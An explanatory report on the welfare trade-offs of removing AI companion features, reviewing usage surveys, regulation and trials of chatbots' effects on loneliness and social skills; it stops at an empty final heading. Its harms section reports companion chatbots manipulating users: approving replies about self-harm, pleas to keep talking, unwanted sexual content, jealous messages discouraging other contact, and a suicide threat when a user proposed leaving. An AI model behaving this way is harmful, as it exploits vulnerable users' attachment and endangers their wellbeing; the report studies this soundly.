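# Weighing the benefits lost against the harms prevented when AI companion features are removed

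## What AI companions offer and what removing them means

An AI companion is a chatbot with which a user has an ongoing emotional or social relationship, whether or not a company designed it for that purpose. People treat these chatbots as friends, confidants, mentors or romantic partners. Simple versions have existed for decades, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, made them far more lifelike, and the industry grew quickly. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

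Companies and lawmakers have begun to remove AI companion features, for all users or only for minors, after deaths and lawsuits linked to them. Removal may protect people, but it also takes away any comfort or practice the features gave, and losing them can itself cause distress. A removal should be judged by its net effect on welfare, which is the harm it prevents minus the benefits it removes and the distress it causes, summed over everyone affected.

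### What makes a chatbot a companion

Definitions of AI companions differ, partly on whether the designer's purpose counts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The California Legislature's *SB243* also applies regardless of intention, covering chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. New York's law of the same year also refers to keeping a user's history and sending unsolicited prompts, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader.

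The choice matters because much companionship happens outside companion apps. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around fictional characters. Respondents were not asked which chatbot they used for which purpose, but a rule that covered only dedicated apps would miss a lot of companionship.

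In any product, companionship comes from a few separable features, or companion capabilities. Rauh and colleagues recorded them by installing five leading apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and working through each one from sign-up to paid subscription.

- Persona is the character the chatbot maintains, with a name, a look, a voice and often a life story. Paradot's characters each come with a job, a city and a set of likes.
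- Memory lets the chatbot bring up what the user confided earlier. Replika adds a diary in the character's voice, which strengthens the impression of a life that continues while the app is closed.
- Affection covers praise, declarations of love and messages about missing the user.
- Unprompted contact means messages that arrive without the user having written first. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika, received one within two minutes, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* It read "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?"
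- Romantic or sexual roleplay ranges from staged dates to explicit text and images.
- Constant availability means that an answer comes at any hour, with no friend to wake and no favour to return.

The five apps combine these differently. Replika gives each user one companion, which they can shape in detail. HiWaifu offers very little customisation but a large stock of ready-made characters. Nomi lacks the games, levels and shops that fill Linky. A company can therefore drop or weaken one capability and still have a companion to sell. It has less control over what users put together themselves. In Elon University's survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality.

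### How many people use them

Estimates of how many American adults use AI companions range from 4% to 27%, and most of that spread comes from how the question is worded. Elon University's May 2026 figure of 27% of adult internet users includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. About a fifth of this group had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey that asked about companionship by name, found that 4% of all adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The 4% figure is close to Elon's figures for loneliness and romantic chat. Use also varies widely with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in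 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

Companion use is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if every respondent without such a friendship used a companion, about four in five companion users would still have a close friend offline, so the stereotype of the friendless user fits only a minority.

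Figures for American teenagers also vary with the wording of the question. The most quoted number comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), but only a third of the teenagers in that survey used companions for social interaction and relationships. Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. The newest survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covers ages 9 to 17. Among the children who use AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Each group is about a third of all children in that age range.

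### The harms behind the removals, and three ways to respond

Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in arguments for removal, and the most serious is encouragement of self-harm. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. Many praised the app for its support, but a few described it replying approvingly to questions about self-harm, according to Scientific American. Those replies came from older, cruder software than today's.

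Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot for emotional support so much that its absence causes distress. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The chatbots' messages included pleas to keep talking, claims to need the user's care, unwanted sexual content and, in one case, a threat of suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through online forums, so the study can't show how common such messages are, but it does show that products on the market send them.

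Whether AI companions displace human contact is harder to establish. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which those who turned to AI when distressed reported poorer mental health. Neither survey can show whether chatbots made people lonelier or lonelier people sought out chatbots.

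Concern about sexual content reaching minors led Italy's data-protection regulator to bar Replika in 2023, partly because the app did not verify ages. In a Common Sense Media survey, 17% of the children who had used chatbots said they had seen or read something from one that they felt was not acceptable for their age, though the question was not limited to sexual content.

A regulator or company that decides to act on these harms has three broad options. Blanket withdrawal removes a capability for every user of a product. The 2023 closure of the companion app Soulmate was the extreme case because it removed every capability at once. Targeted design change keeps the product but alters the features that seem to cause the harm. For example, a developer might stop the "I miss you" messages and leave persona and memory unchanged. At-risk restriction removes or limits a capability only for people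 more likely to be hurt, whom the company identifies by age or signs of distress. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) supports an age restriction and points to the proposed federal GUARD Act, which would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots.

Age restrictions work only as well as age assurance, the methods used to estimate or check whether a user is an adult. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used one.

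### Four quantities

If a town closed its public swimming pool after a run of accidents, the council would need to know four things to judge the decision. Nearly the same four apply to removing features from AI companions.

The benefit lost is the value people got from a feature and cannot get elsewhere. If a pool closes, a child learning to swim there loses a great deal, while a family with a pool in the garden loses almost nothing. In Elon University's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, but 59% would rather talk to friends or family and 11% would rather talk to AI. The loss from removing companion features may be modest on average but severe for some people. One respondent, isolated by poor health, described relying on AI for all social needs.

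Removing a companion feature prevents only the harm that would otherwise have happened and does not simply happen elsewhere. That is always less than the total harm recorded among users, some of whom would have been harmed anyway. Loneliness surveys fall short here because a regulator can credit a removal only with preventing the loneliness that the chatbot caused.

When a pool closes, some swimmers take the bus to a supervised pool in the next town and others swim in the river. Companion users also have many alternatives. In Elon University's survey, 47% of respondents regularly used two or more chatbots. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who build their own companions, describes users who store the persona and its records separately from any one model so that they can load the same character into another company's system. Such substitution changes both the benefits lost and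 the harms prevented. A move to a safer product recovers some of the benefit, while a move to a riskier one offsets some of the harm prevented or causes more harm than was prevented. An assessor who adjusts both quantities for substitution and then also enters it as a separate loss counts it twice.

Transition cost is the one-off disruption of the closure itself. The pensioners who met at the pool every morning, for example, spend a lonely winter before they find somewhere else. Elon University asked respondents how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. People often misjudge their own future feelings, so these answers are a rough guide. When Soulmate closed, dozens of its users contacted Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, and many described deep grief. Those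 who got in touch were probably the most attached.

The harms of AI companions and the losses from removing them also tend to fall on the same people. In Common Sense Media's survey, 47% of children who find it harder to make friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 37% of those who do not find it hard at all. If a company restricts companions for lonely or distressed children because they face the greatest danger, it may be taking practice away from the children who have the most use for it.

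### Worse off than what?

Each of these quantities depends on what would have happened to the same people otherwise. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's life with two alternatives, a world without the AI companion and a world in which the companion is more responsibly designed. They count a person as harmed if they are worse off overall than in either world, which seems to mean at least one of the two. In their example, a companion sends jealous messages that discourage contact with other people. It harms a user who becomes isolated if a better-designed companion would not have had that effect.

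Whether a companion has helped or harmed someone can depend on what it is compared with. A hypothetical retired man who lives alone might score 5 out of 10 for well-being without a companion. With his present companion he scores 6, because the evening conversations cheer him up, although its jealous messages have led him to give up his bowls club. With a version that offered the same conversation without the jealousy, he would score 8. The present companion therefore leaves him one point better off than having none, but two points worse off than the better design would.

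Each comparison also supports a different remedy. Harm relative to the better design is a reason for targeted design change, which would take the man from 6 to 8, but not for withdrawal, which would take him from 6 to 5. Another user might be at 3 with the companion, 5 without it and 4 with the best available redesign. That user is harmed on both comparisons and gains more from withdrawal than from redesign. Because the word "harm" covers both comparisons, a regulator can easily make the mistake of citing harm relative to one alternative to justify a measure that produces the other.

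A comparison with a "better designed" product also needs a limit, because any product looks worse than an imaginary perfect one. Knox and colleagues call for realistic alternatives. They do not count a failure to benefit someone as harm, and they do not weigh harm to one person against benefit to another. Those limits are reasonable for a catalogue of dangers, but an estimate of net welfare has to include benefits and add up the effects across people.

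Removing a companion also differs from a world in which the retired man never had one, because he has now lost it. The loss may put him at 4 for some months, or send him to another app. Researchers can get closer to observing the effects of removal by asking existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent with others. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of the participants, so the result is weak evidence about people attached to a companion. Volunteers who know they will have the assistant back in a fortnight also haven't lost it. The same method could still be used to study companions.

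Offering a better-designed companion resembles harm reduction in public health, which lowers the damage from a behaviour without requiring people to stop it, as needle exchanges do for people who inject drugs. For companions, harm reduction would mean changing the chatbot or the conditions of its use while people keep talking to it. Brookings starts from the opposite model, used for unsafe drugs and medical devices, in which the regulator keeps a harmful product off the market.

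## What trials of companion chatbots found

Of the four quantities, researchers can measure the benefit lost most directly. They randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or do something else, then compare the groups. If the chatbot group ends up much better off, a company that removes a companion takes something valuable from its ordinary users. Nearly all trials so far measure loneliness, and their results depend heavily on how soon after a conversation the researchers ask about it.

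### Relief within minutes

The best evidence of benefit comes from short conversations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited adults online and compared a 15-minute chat with a companion chatbot to other ways of spending the time. They built the chatbot, named Jessie, on GPT-3, an early large language model. According to Sasin's business school summary of the study, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they programmed it to be caring and friendly, to pause before replying as a person would, and to remember the last 40 messages.

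Talking to a companion chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. An ordinary AI assistant lowered it only slightly, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In one experiment, people talked to the chatbot every day for a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness. One participant who had doubts at the start said it had "become a rather pleasant routine", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine.

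The gap between the companion and the ordinary assistant suggests that much of the relief depends on the companion capabilities. A company that made its companion as neutral as an office assistant might therefore remove most of the comfort while keeping the product. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mainly to feeling heard. But their chatbot differed from the assistant in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which single capability a company could drop without much loss.

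Participants also felt more relief than they had expected. People may therefore underestimate how much a chat helps them, at least for a short while afterwards. This is a further reason to doubt surveys, such as Elon University's, that ask people how much they would miss a chatbot.

All of these experiments measure how people say they feel at the time. Someone who has just had a pleasant 15-minute conversation, and can probably guess what the experimenters hope to see, is likely to report feeling better. The relief may still be real, but these experiments don't show whether any of it remains a month later.

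### Little change after weeks

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The study measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them.

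The Replika group ended up about as lonely as the word-game group, and the groups did not differ on a scale of social health or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The only difference was in a measure of wanting company, support or someone to talk to, on which the Replika group scored 1.95 out of 5 after a week, against 1.46 for the word-game group. That gap had closed by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher score as a stronger wish to connect with other people. But participants were asked only what they wanted "right now", so it could equally mean that the chatbot left them wanting something it had not given them.

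Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. Most people who are given a companion they didn't look for would evidently lose very little if it were removed. But they are not much like Replika's own customers, who chose the app themselves.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial at the university in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the team had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely on the UCLA scale. Thomas's *Texting a random stranger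 better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* puts the fall at around 9% for them and around 2% for each of the other two groups.

Students did report less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But students were more likely to express care in return when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that this is what chatbots lack, because their users receive support but never get to give any.

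PsyPost describes a study by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo in which Replika reduced college students' loneliness more than standard support activities did. So companions may sometimes help beyond the moment, though the larger and longer trials tend to suggest otherwise.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a bigger trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They divided them into nine groups, each with a different combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and subject (personal, non-personal or open), and measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned mode and subject made no significant difference to any of the four measures. The first version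 of the paper, which is still widely quoted, reported some differences between conditions that are absent from the revised version.

The largest trial found that daily personal conversations with AI did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. At the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that the first group rated the conversations as pleasant.

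The size of the harm matters as much as its direction. In their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out people's scores are). A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. With a sample this large, an effect can be statistically significant and still too small for any one person to notice.

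The difference in sample size is another reason the French result need not contradict the smaller trials. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. That is 0.06 with the 4,000 people per group that the French plan assumed, 0.40 with about 99 per group, as at UBC, and 0.45 with about 78, as in the Replika trial. The UBC and Replika trials rule out a large lasting effect of the chatbot in either direction, but they can't distinguish a small benefit or a small harm from no effect.

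### How relief and no gain can both be true

The short experiments measure how people feel at the moment, which can change in fifteen minutes, while the long ones measure lasting circumstances. A pleasant chat does not change a person's answer to "There is no one I can turn to", another item on the UCLA scale.

Suppose a woman's loneliness usually stands at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an evening chat with her companion lowers it by 8 points for two hours. Even if she gets this relief every evening for a month, her average over a 16-hour waking day falls by only 1 point, to 49. If the standard deviation of scores is 20 points, that is a change of 0.05 standard deviations, far below what the UBC and Replika trials could reliably detect.

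Now suppose the chat replaces a phone call to her sister, which would have lowered her loneliness by the same 8 points but for four hours, bringing her daily average down to 48. Although the chat cheered her up, she is slightly lonelier over the day than she would have been with the call. She feels the improvement from the chatbot but can't feel the larger one she missed, so she can honestly report that the chatbot helps.

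There is some evidence that chats replace human contact. The French participants spent less time in person with friends and family, and Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may prolong someone's brooding and make them less inclined to go out or call somebody. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most of them used AI for work, so it seems that small everyday contacts also affect loneliness and that chatbots can displace them without being companions.

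Dunigan Folk, another loneliness researcher, compared chatbots to "social junk food" in an interview with 404 Media. This fits the UBC results better than the French ones. Sam's users felt better in the moment and were about as lonely afterwards as the journal writers, whereas the French participants got worse.

### What each comparison can reveal

Each trial measures a chatbot's effect relative to the trial's comparison group, so a regulator who quotes a result without the comparison can easily misinterpret it.

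| Comparison | Trial | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | De Freitas and colleagues; UBC | Whether a chatbot matches human contact | Whether it helps someone who has nobody to talk to |
| A daily journal | UBC | Whether a chatbot does more than a moment's daily reflection | Whether either does more than nothing |
| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano | Whether conversation does more than another pleasant phone habit | Whether both habits crowd out something better |
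| Life as usual | Fréget and colleagues | The total effect of adding daily AI conversations | Whether the AI or the daily attention to personal problems caused it |
| Other kinds of chatbot use | Fang and colleagues | Whether voice or subject matters | Whether chatbot use as such helps or harms |

The journal group at UBC shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Without it, the researchers would have seen loneliness fall 2% among Sam's users and might have credited the chatbot. A journal group would also have helped in the French trial. Talking about one's worries every day for a month might lower anyone's mood, even without an AI, and a group that wrote about personal matters instead would have shown how much of the harm the AI caused.

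The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group that went without a chatbot. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the early version of the paper reported that loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks across all nine groups. Either change might have come from the season or from taking part in a study, rather than from the chatbots.

Of these comparisons, life as usual is the closest to a removal, since most people who lose a companion chatbot go back to whatever else they would have done. The UBC trial suggests that students like its participants might be better off if a company or university paired them up to text each other when it took a chatbot away. The students who texted in pairs were also the most likely to keep up their routine after the study ended.

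A larger gap in all of the trials is that they gave chatbots to people who had mostly not asked for one, so they don't measure what people lose when a chatbot they chose is taken away. Measuring that loss requires studying existing users.

### A year with Character.AI

In the longest study of existing users, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users recruited through Prolific, then surveyed them again about a year later. Of the 439 who remained in the study, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

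The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided. Users who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a coefficient of −0.17 for intensity, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplied together, these links imply that a user whose engagement was one standard deviation higher would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether heavy use led people to lose friends or the other way around.

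The missing 743 people are a more serious problem. Most had left Prolific, where 60% of the original sample was no longer active. People who used Character.AI intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being at the start. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but some of that difference must come from happier people dropping out, not from a decline among companion users.

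Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout with a Heckman correction, which uses people's answers to the first survey to estimate their chance of returning and accounts for it in the analysis. The correction can only use reasons for dropping out that the first survey captured. If one user left because she had met someone and lost interest in online surveys, and another because he had become depressed, the data would include neither reason.

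The 108 people who stopped using the chatbots are a poor guide to the effects of removal, because they chose to stop. Users with an intensity one standard deviation higher had almost twice the odds of continuing, so those who quit tended to be those to whom the chatbots mattered less. They also left at a time that suited them, perhaps because they had found something better. A company that withdraws a companion also cuts off the people who would have been the last to leave.

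At the start of the same survey, users gave an average rating of 4.97 out of 7 to the statement that they would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available. Trials find almost no benefit to lose, but people can be sorry to lose something that was not improving their lives. The rating doesn't measure lasting harm, and only studies of users who lost a companion against their will, as Replika and Soulmate users did in 2023, can show whether the regret leads to it.

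*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months, and its results leave the direction of cause unclear. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Attrition is a problem here as well, since 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026).

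In a study described by Aalto University, researchers compared the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after each first mentioned the app. They also compared these users with similar ones. After first mentioning Replika, users wrote more about relationships, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison with similar users makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count alone, but it can't rule out that people start using and mentioning Replika just as their lives are getting harder.

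### Heavy, lonely and attached users

Restricting companion features only for at-risk users depends on identifying in advance the people whom a companion harms. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the chatbot's effect differs between groups, making some people worse off while doing others no harm. Showing that one group of users is worse off than others does not establish this. CRÉDOC, a French research institute, found in a survey that 40% of people who used AI for emotional or relational purposes often or always felt lonely, compared with 18% of the rest of the population, but many of those users were surely lonely before they started.

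In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, but not how long people talked beyond the daily minimum, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The associations were also small, with no coefficient above 0.06 in the early version of the paper, according to Guingrich and Graziano's summary.

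Suppose a company restricts the most intensive tenth of its users, hoping to protect the tenth who see other people least. If the Character.AI coefficient of −0.17 is treated as a plain correlation, roughly 16 of every 100 restricted users would be in the group the company wanted to protect, compared with 10 if it had picked users at random. The other 84 would lose their companion despite being outside that group.

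The results for lonely users conflict. De Freitas and colleagues found relief among people who started out lonelier. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users in which people with small social networks who sought out virtual friends had a poor sense of well-being. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika group by mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures, and the 31 more vulnerable people reported no greater effect on their social lives than the 47 others. Groups that small could reliably reveal only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, so the result is reassuring about large harms but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

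Some isolated people may have more to gain. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, noted that university students have plenty of chances to meet others, and thought companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used an AI chatbot. The chatbot may not have caused the decline, but the result is a reason for caution before restricting companions for everyone who scores as lonely.

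The findings on attachment are hard to interpret. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported a bigger effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), and they mostly thought the effect was good. But seeing the chatbot as more humanlike was not linked to scores on the social health scale. Word-game players who saw the game as more humanlike also reported bigger effects, though the link was weaker, so part of the correlation may just reflect how some people answer questionnaires. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more social attraction to it were more emotionally dependent on it. That is a plausible warning sign, but dependence and attraction are so close in meaning that a link between them is almost inevitable.

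People also become attached to chatbots as they use them. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used a chatbot daily for personal and emotional conversation and grew more attached to it, though not more dependent on it. On Character.AI, intensive use at the start predicted more use for companionship a year later. A company that screened its users only at sign-up would miss those who became attached afterwards.

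These differences are too weak to use in deciding who should lose access to a companion. They may be strong enough to justify an easy, reversible step, such as checking on a heavy user or pausing messages that urge the user to come back, because a mistake there does very little harm to the other 84 people. Stronger evidence would come from trials that name their subgroups in advance and are large enough to compare them. Fréget and colleagues' plan meets both conditions, with separate comparisons by loneliness at the start, age, gender, remote work and relationship status.

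Lawmakers who restrict companions for one group usually choose minors, but the trials provide almost no evidence about minors. The Replika trial, the Character.AI panel and the French study enrolled only adults, and the youngest participants at UBC had already started university. A 13-year-old who is still learning how friendships work might benefit more from a companion than these adults did, or be harmed more, and the averages above don't show which.

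## Social skills training as a standard of benefit

Defenders of AI companions often say that shy or isolated people use them to practise conversation. Trials of general companionship can't show whether this practice works, because they mostly measured loneliness, and a person could be just as lonely after a month with a chatbot but better at talking to people. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, argue that chatbots let users rehearse conversations and build confidence with little at stake, and that users can then carry these skills into real life.

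Clinicians have long taught social skills and tested the results. Their programmes are social practice interventions, which build skill or confidence through rehearsal, feedback and using the skills with real people. A regulator can use these programmes as a standard for judging claims that AI companions offer similar benefits.

### A session of PEERS

The Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills, or PEERS, teaches autistic teenagers how to make and keep friends. Idris, van Pelt and colleagues (2022) tested the Dutch version in *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version*. In this version, groups of 4 to 10 teenagers meet for 90 minutes a week over 14 weeks.

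The leaders begin by reviewing last week's homework with the teenagers, who describe how their attempts with real classmates went. The leaders then teach one skill as concrete rules. One rule for conversations is "don't be an interviewer", because a stream of questions can come across as domineering. The leaders act out the skill, the teenagers rehearse it, and the leaders correct them. *Perceived and Observed Treatment Gains Following PEERS* describes a version in which teenagers also earn points for taking part and finishing homework. The leaders end by setting new homework, which is to use the skill with peers during the week.

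Meanwhile the parents meet in another room and learn to act as coaches. *The ACCEPT-study* describes how the two groups then reunite to go over the lesson and the homework. The course topics include two-way conversation, joining a group, hosting a get-together and handling rejection or gossip. Some rules depend on the country. American teenagers learn to react to gossip with amazement, while Dutch teenagers learn to look unimpressed.

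Idris and colleagues randomly assigned 106 autistic teenagers to PEERS or to an equally long group course on topics such as planning and emotions. This is a harder test than comparing PEERS with a waiting list, because both groups got weekly company and adult attention. Teenagers who took PEERS and their parents reported more improvement in the teenagers' social skills than the other group did. The PEERS group's average score on a skills questionnaire rose from 82 to 91, while the other group's rose from 85 to 89.

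But the main test was a filmed three-minute conversation with a stranger of about the same age. Raters who didn't know which course each teenager had taken saw no more improvement after PEERS than after the other course. Teachers, who didn't know either, reported similar progress in both groups. So the advantage appeared only in ratings by people who knew which course the teenager had taken. With only about 80 teenagers assessed at the end of the course, though, the trial could easily have missed a gain smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

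Other trials also had mixed results outside the clinic. In a Polish trial, *Effects of Social Skills Training for Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum*, the average number of get-togethers with peers rose from 1.3 to 4.5 among 12 teenagers who took PEERS and fell from 2.3 to 1.3 among 17 on a waiting list. In another Polish trial with 15 young adults, *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum*, participants learned the rules but did not meet friends more often than those on the waiting list.

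*The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials* pooled 13 trials of social skills groups with 967 participants. The average effect was 0.96 standard deviations, or 0.60 after adjustment, but effects in single trials ranged from −0.58 to 3.42, and the six trials with later follow-ups showed no statistically reliable effect. Results also depend on who does the rating. According to *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder*, two earlier meta-analyses found small gains when parents and outside observers did the rating, none when teachers did, and large gains when the children rated themselves, though the children had mostly gained knowledge and changed their behaviour less. People who defend companion features can fairly point out that even this well-tested training carries over unevenly.

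### Graded exposure for social anxiety

People with social anxiety disorder have an intense and lasting fear that others will judge them badly, and they avoid the situations that set it off. In exposure therapy, they face those situations in a planned way, usually as part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which also addresses the beliefs behind the fear.

Clemmensen, Bouchard and colleagues (2020), in *Study Protocol*, describe a typical course of ten weekly one-hour sessions. In the first, the therapist explains social anxiety and the avoidance that keeps it going. In the next three, patient and therapist examine the patient's fearful beliefs. Sessions five to nine use exposure, in which the patient predicts what will go wrong in a situation, enters it and compares the prediction with what happened. Therapists also urge patients to break their own strict rules, for example by sneezing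 or putting a napkin on their head, to learn that they can survive looking foolish. The last session prepares patients for relapses.

In the virtual-reality version, the patient wears a headset and watches 360-degree films of a bus ride, a school cafeteria and a job interview. On the bus, the system that announces the stops is broken, so the patient has to ask the driver when to get off. The rest of the film depends on whether the patient asks. Clemmensen and colleagues point out that a therapist can make the scene worse than anything the patient is likely to meet outside.

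The evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for social anxiety disorder is stronger than the evidence for social skills groups. *Psychological and pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults* (Mayo-Wilson, Dias and colleagues, 2014) is a network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that have each been tested against a third. A Japanese guideline, *Clinical practice guideline for social anxiety disorder* (2021), notes that individual CBT was the only treatment in that analysis, including drugs, that beat both a waiting list and a placebo. *Psychological Group-Treatments of Social Anxiety Disorder* (Wersebe, Sijbrandij and Cuijpers, 2013) found that group CBT had an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations across 11 trials, with some sign that journals had published favourable results more readily.

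A 2025 meta-analysis of 17 trials with 943 people, summarised in Abella's *VR may help manage anxiety symptoms* (2025), found that virtual reality outperformed a waiting list by 0.48 standard deviations and did not differ from other therapies. Clemmensen and colleagues caution that comparison with a waiting list can inflate a treatment's apparent benefit, because people told to wait seem to improve less than they otherwise would.

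It is less certain whether simulated practice alone carries over to real people. *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure* (Arnfred, Zeka and colleagues, 2025) compared headsets with real-life exercises among 177 patients in Danish clinics. The headset group chose from 13 scenarios, each with four to six scenes of rising difficulty. Both groups improved by about the same amount, though the trial fell short of its target of 302 patients and was missing a lot of data. Both groups also did real-life exposure as homework, so the headset group had practised with real people too.

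A smaller trial by Kampmann and colleagues tested exposure without the rest of CBT, giving 20 patients virtual exposure and 20 real-life exposure. *The Use of Virtual Reality Interventions to Promote Positive Mental Health* reports that symptoms fell in both groups but fell further with real-life exposure, and that the gap remained three months later.

These trials are the best support for the idea that time with artificial people can reduce fear of real ones. But the trials use artificial people to make patients uncomfortable, while most companions are meant to make users comfortable.

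### Practising with an AI

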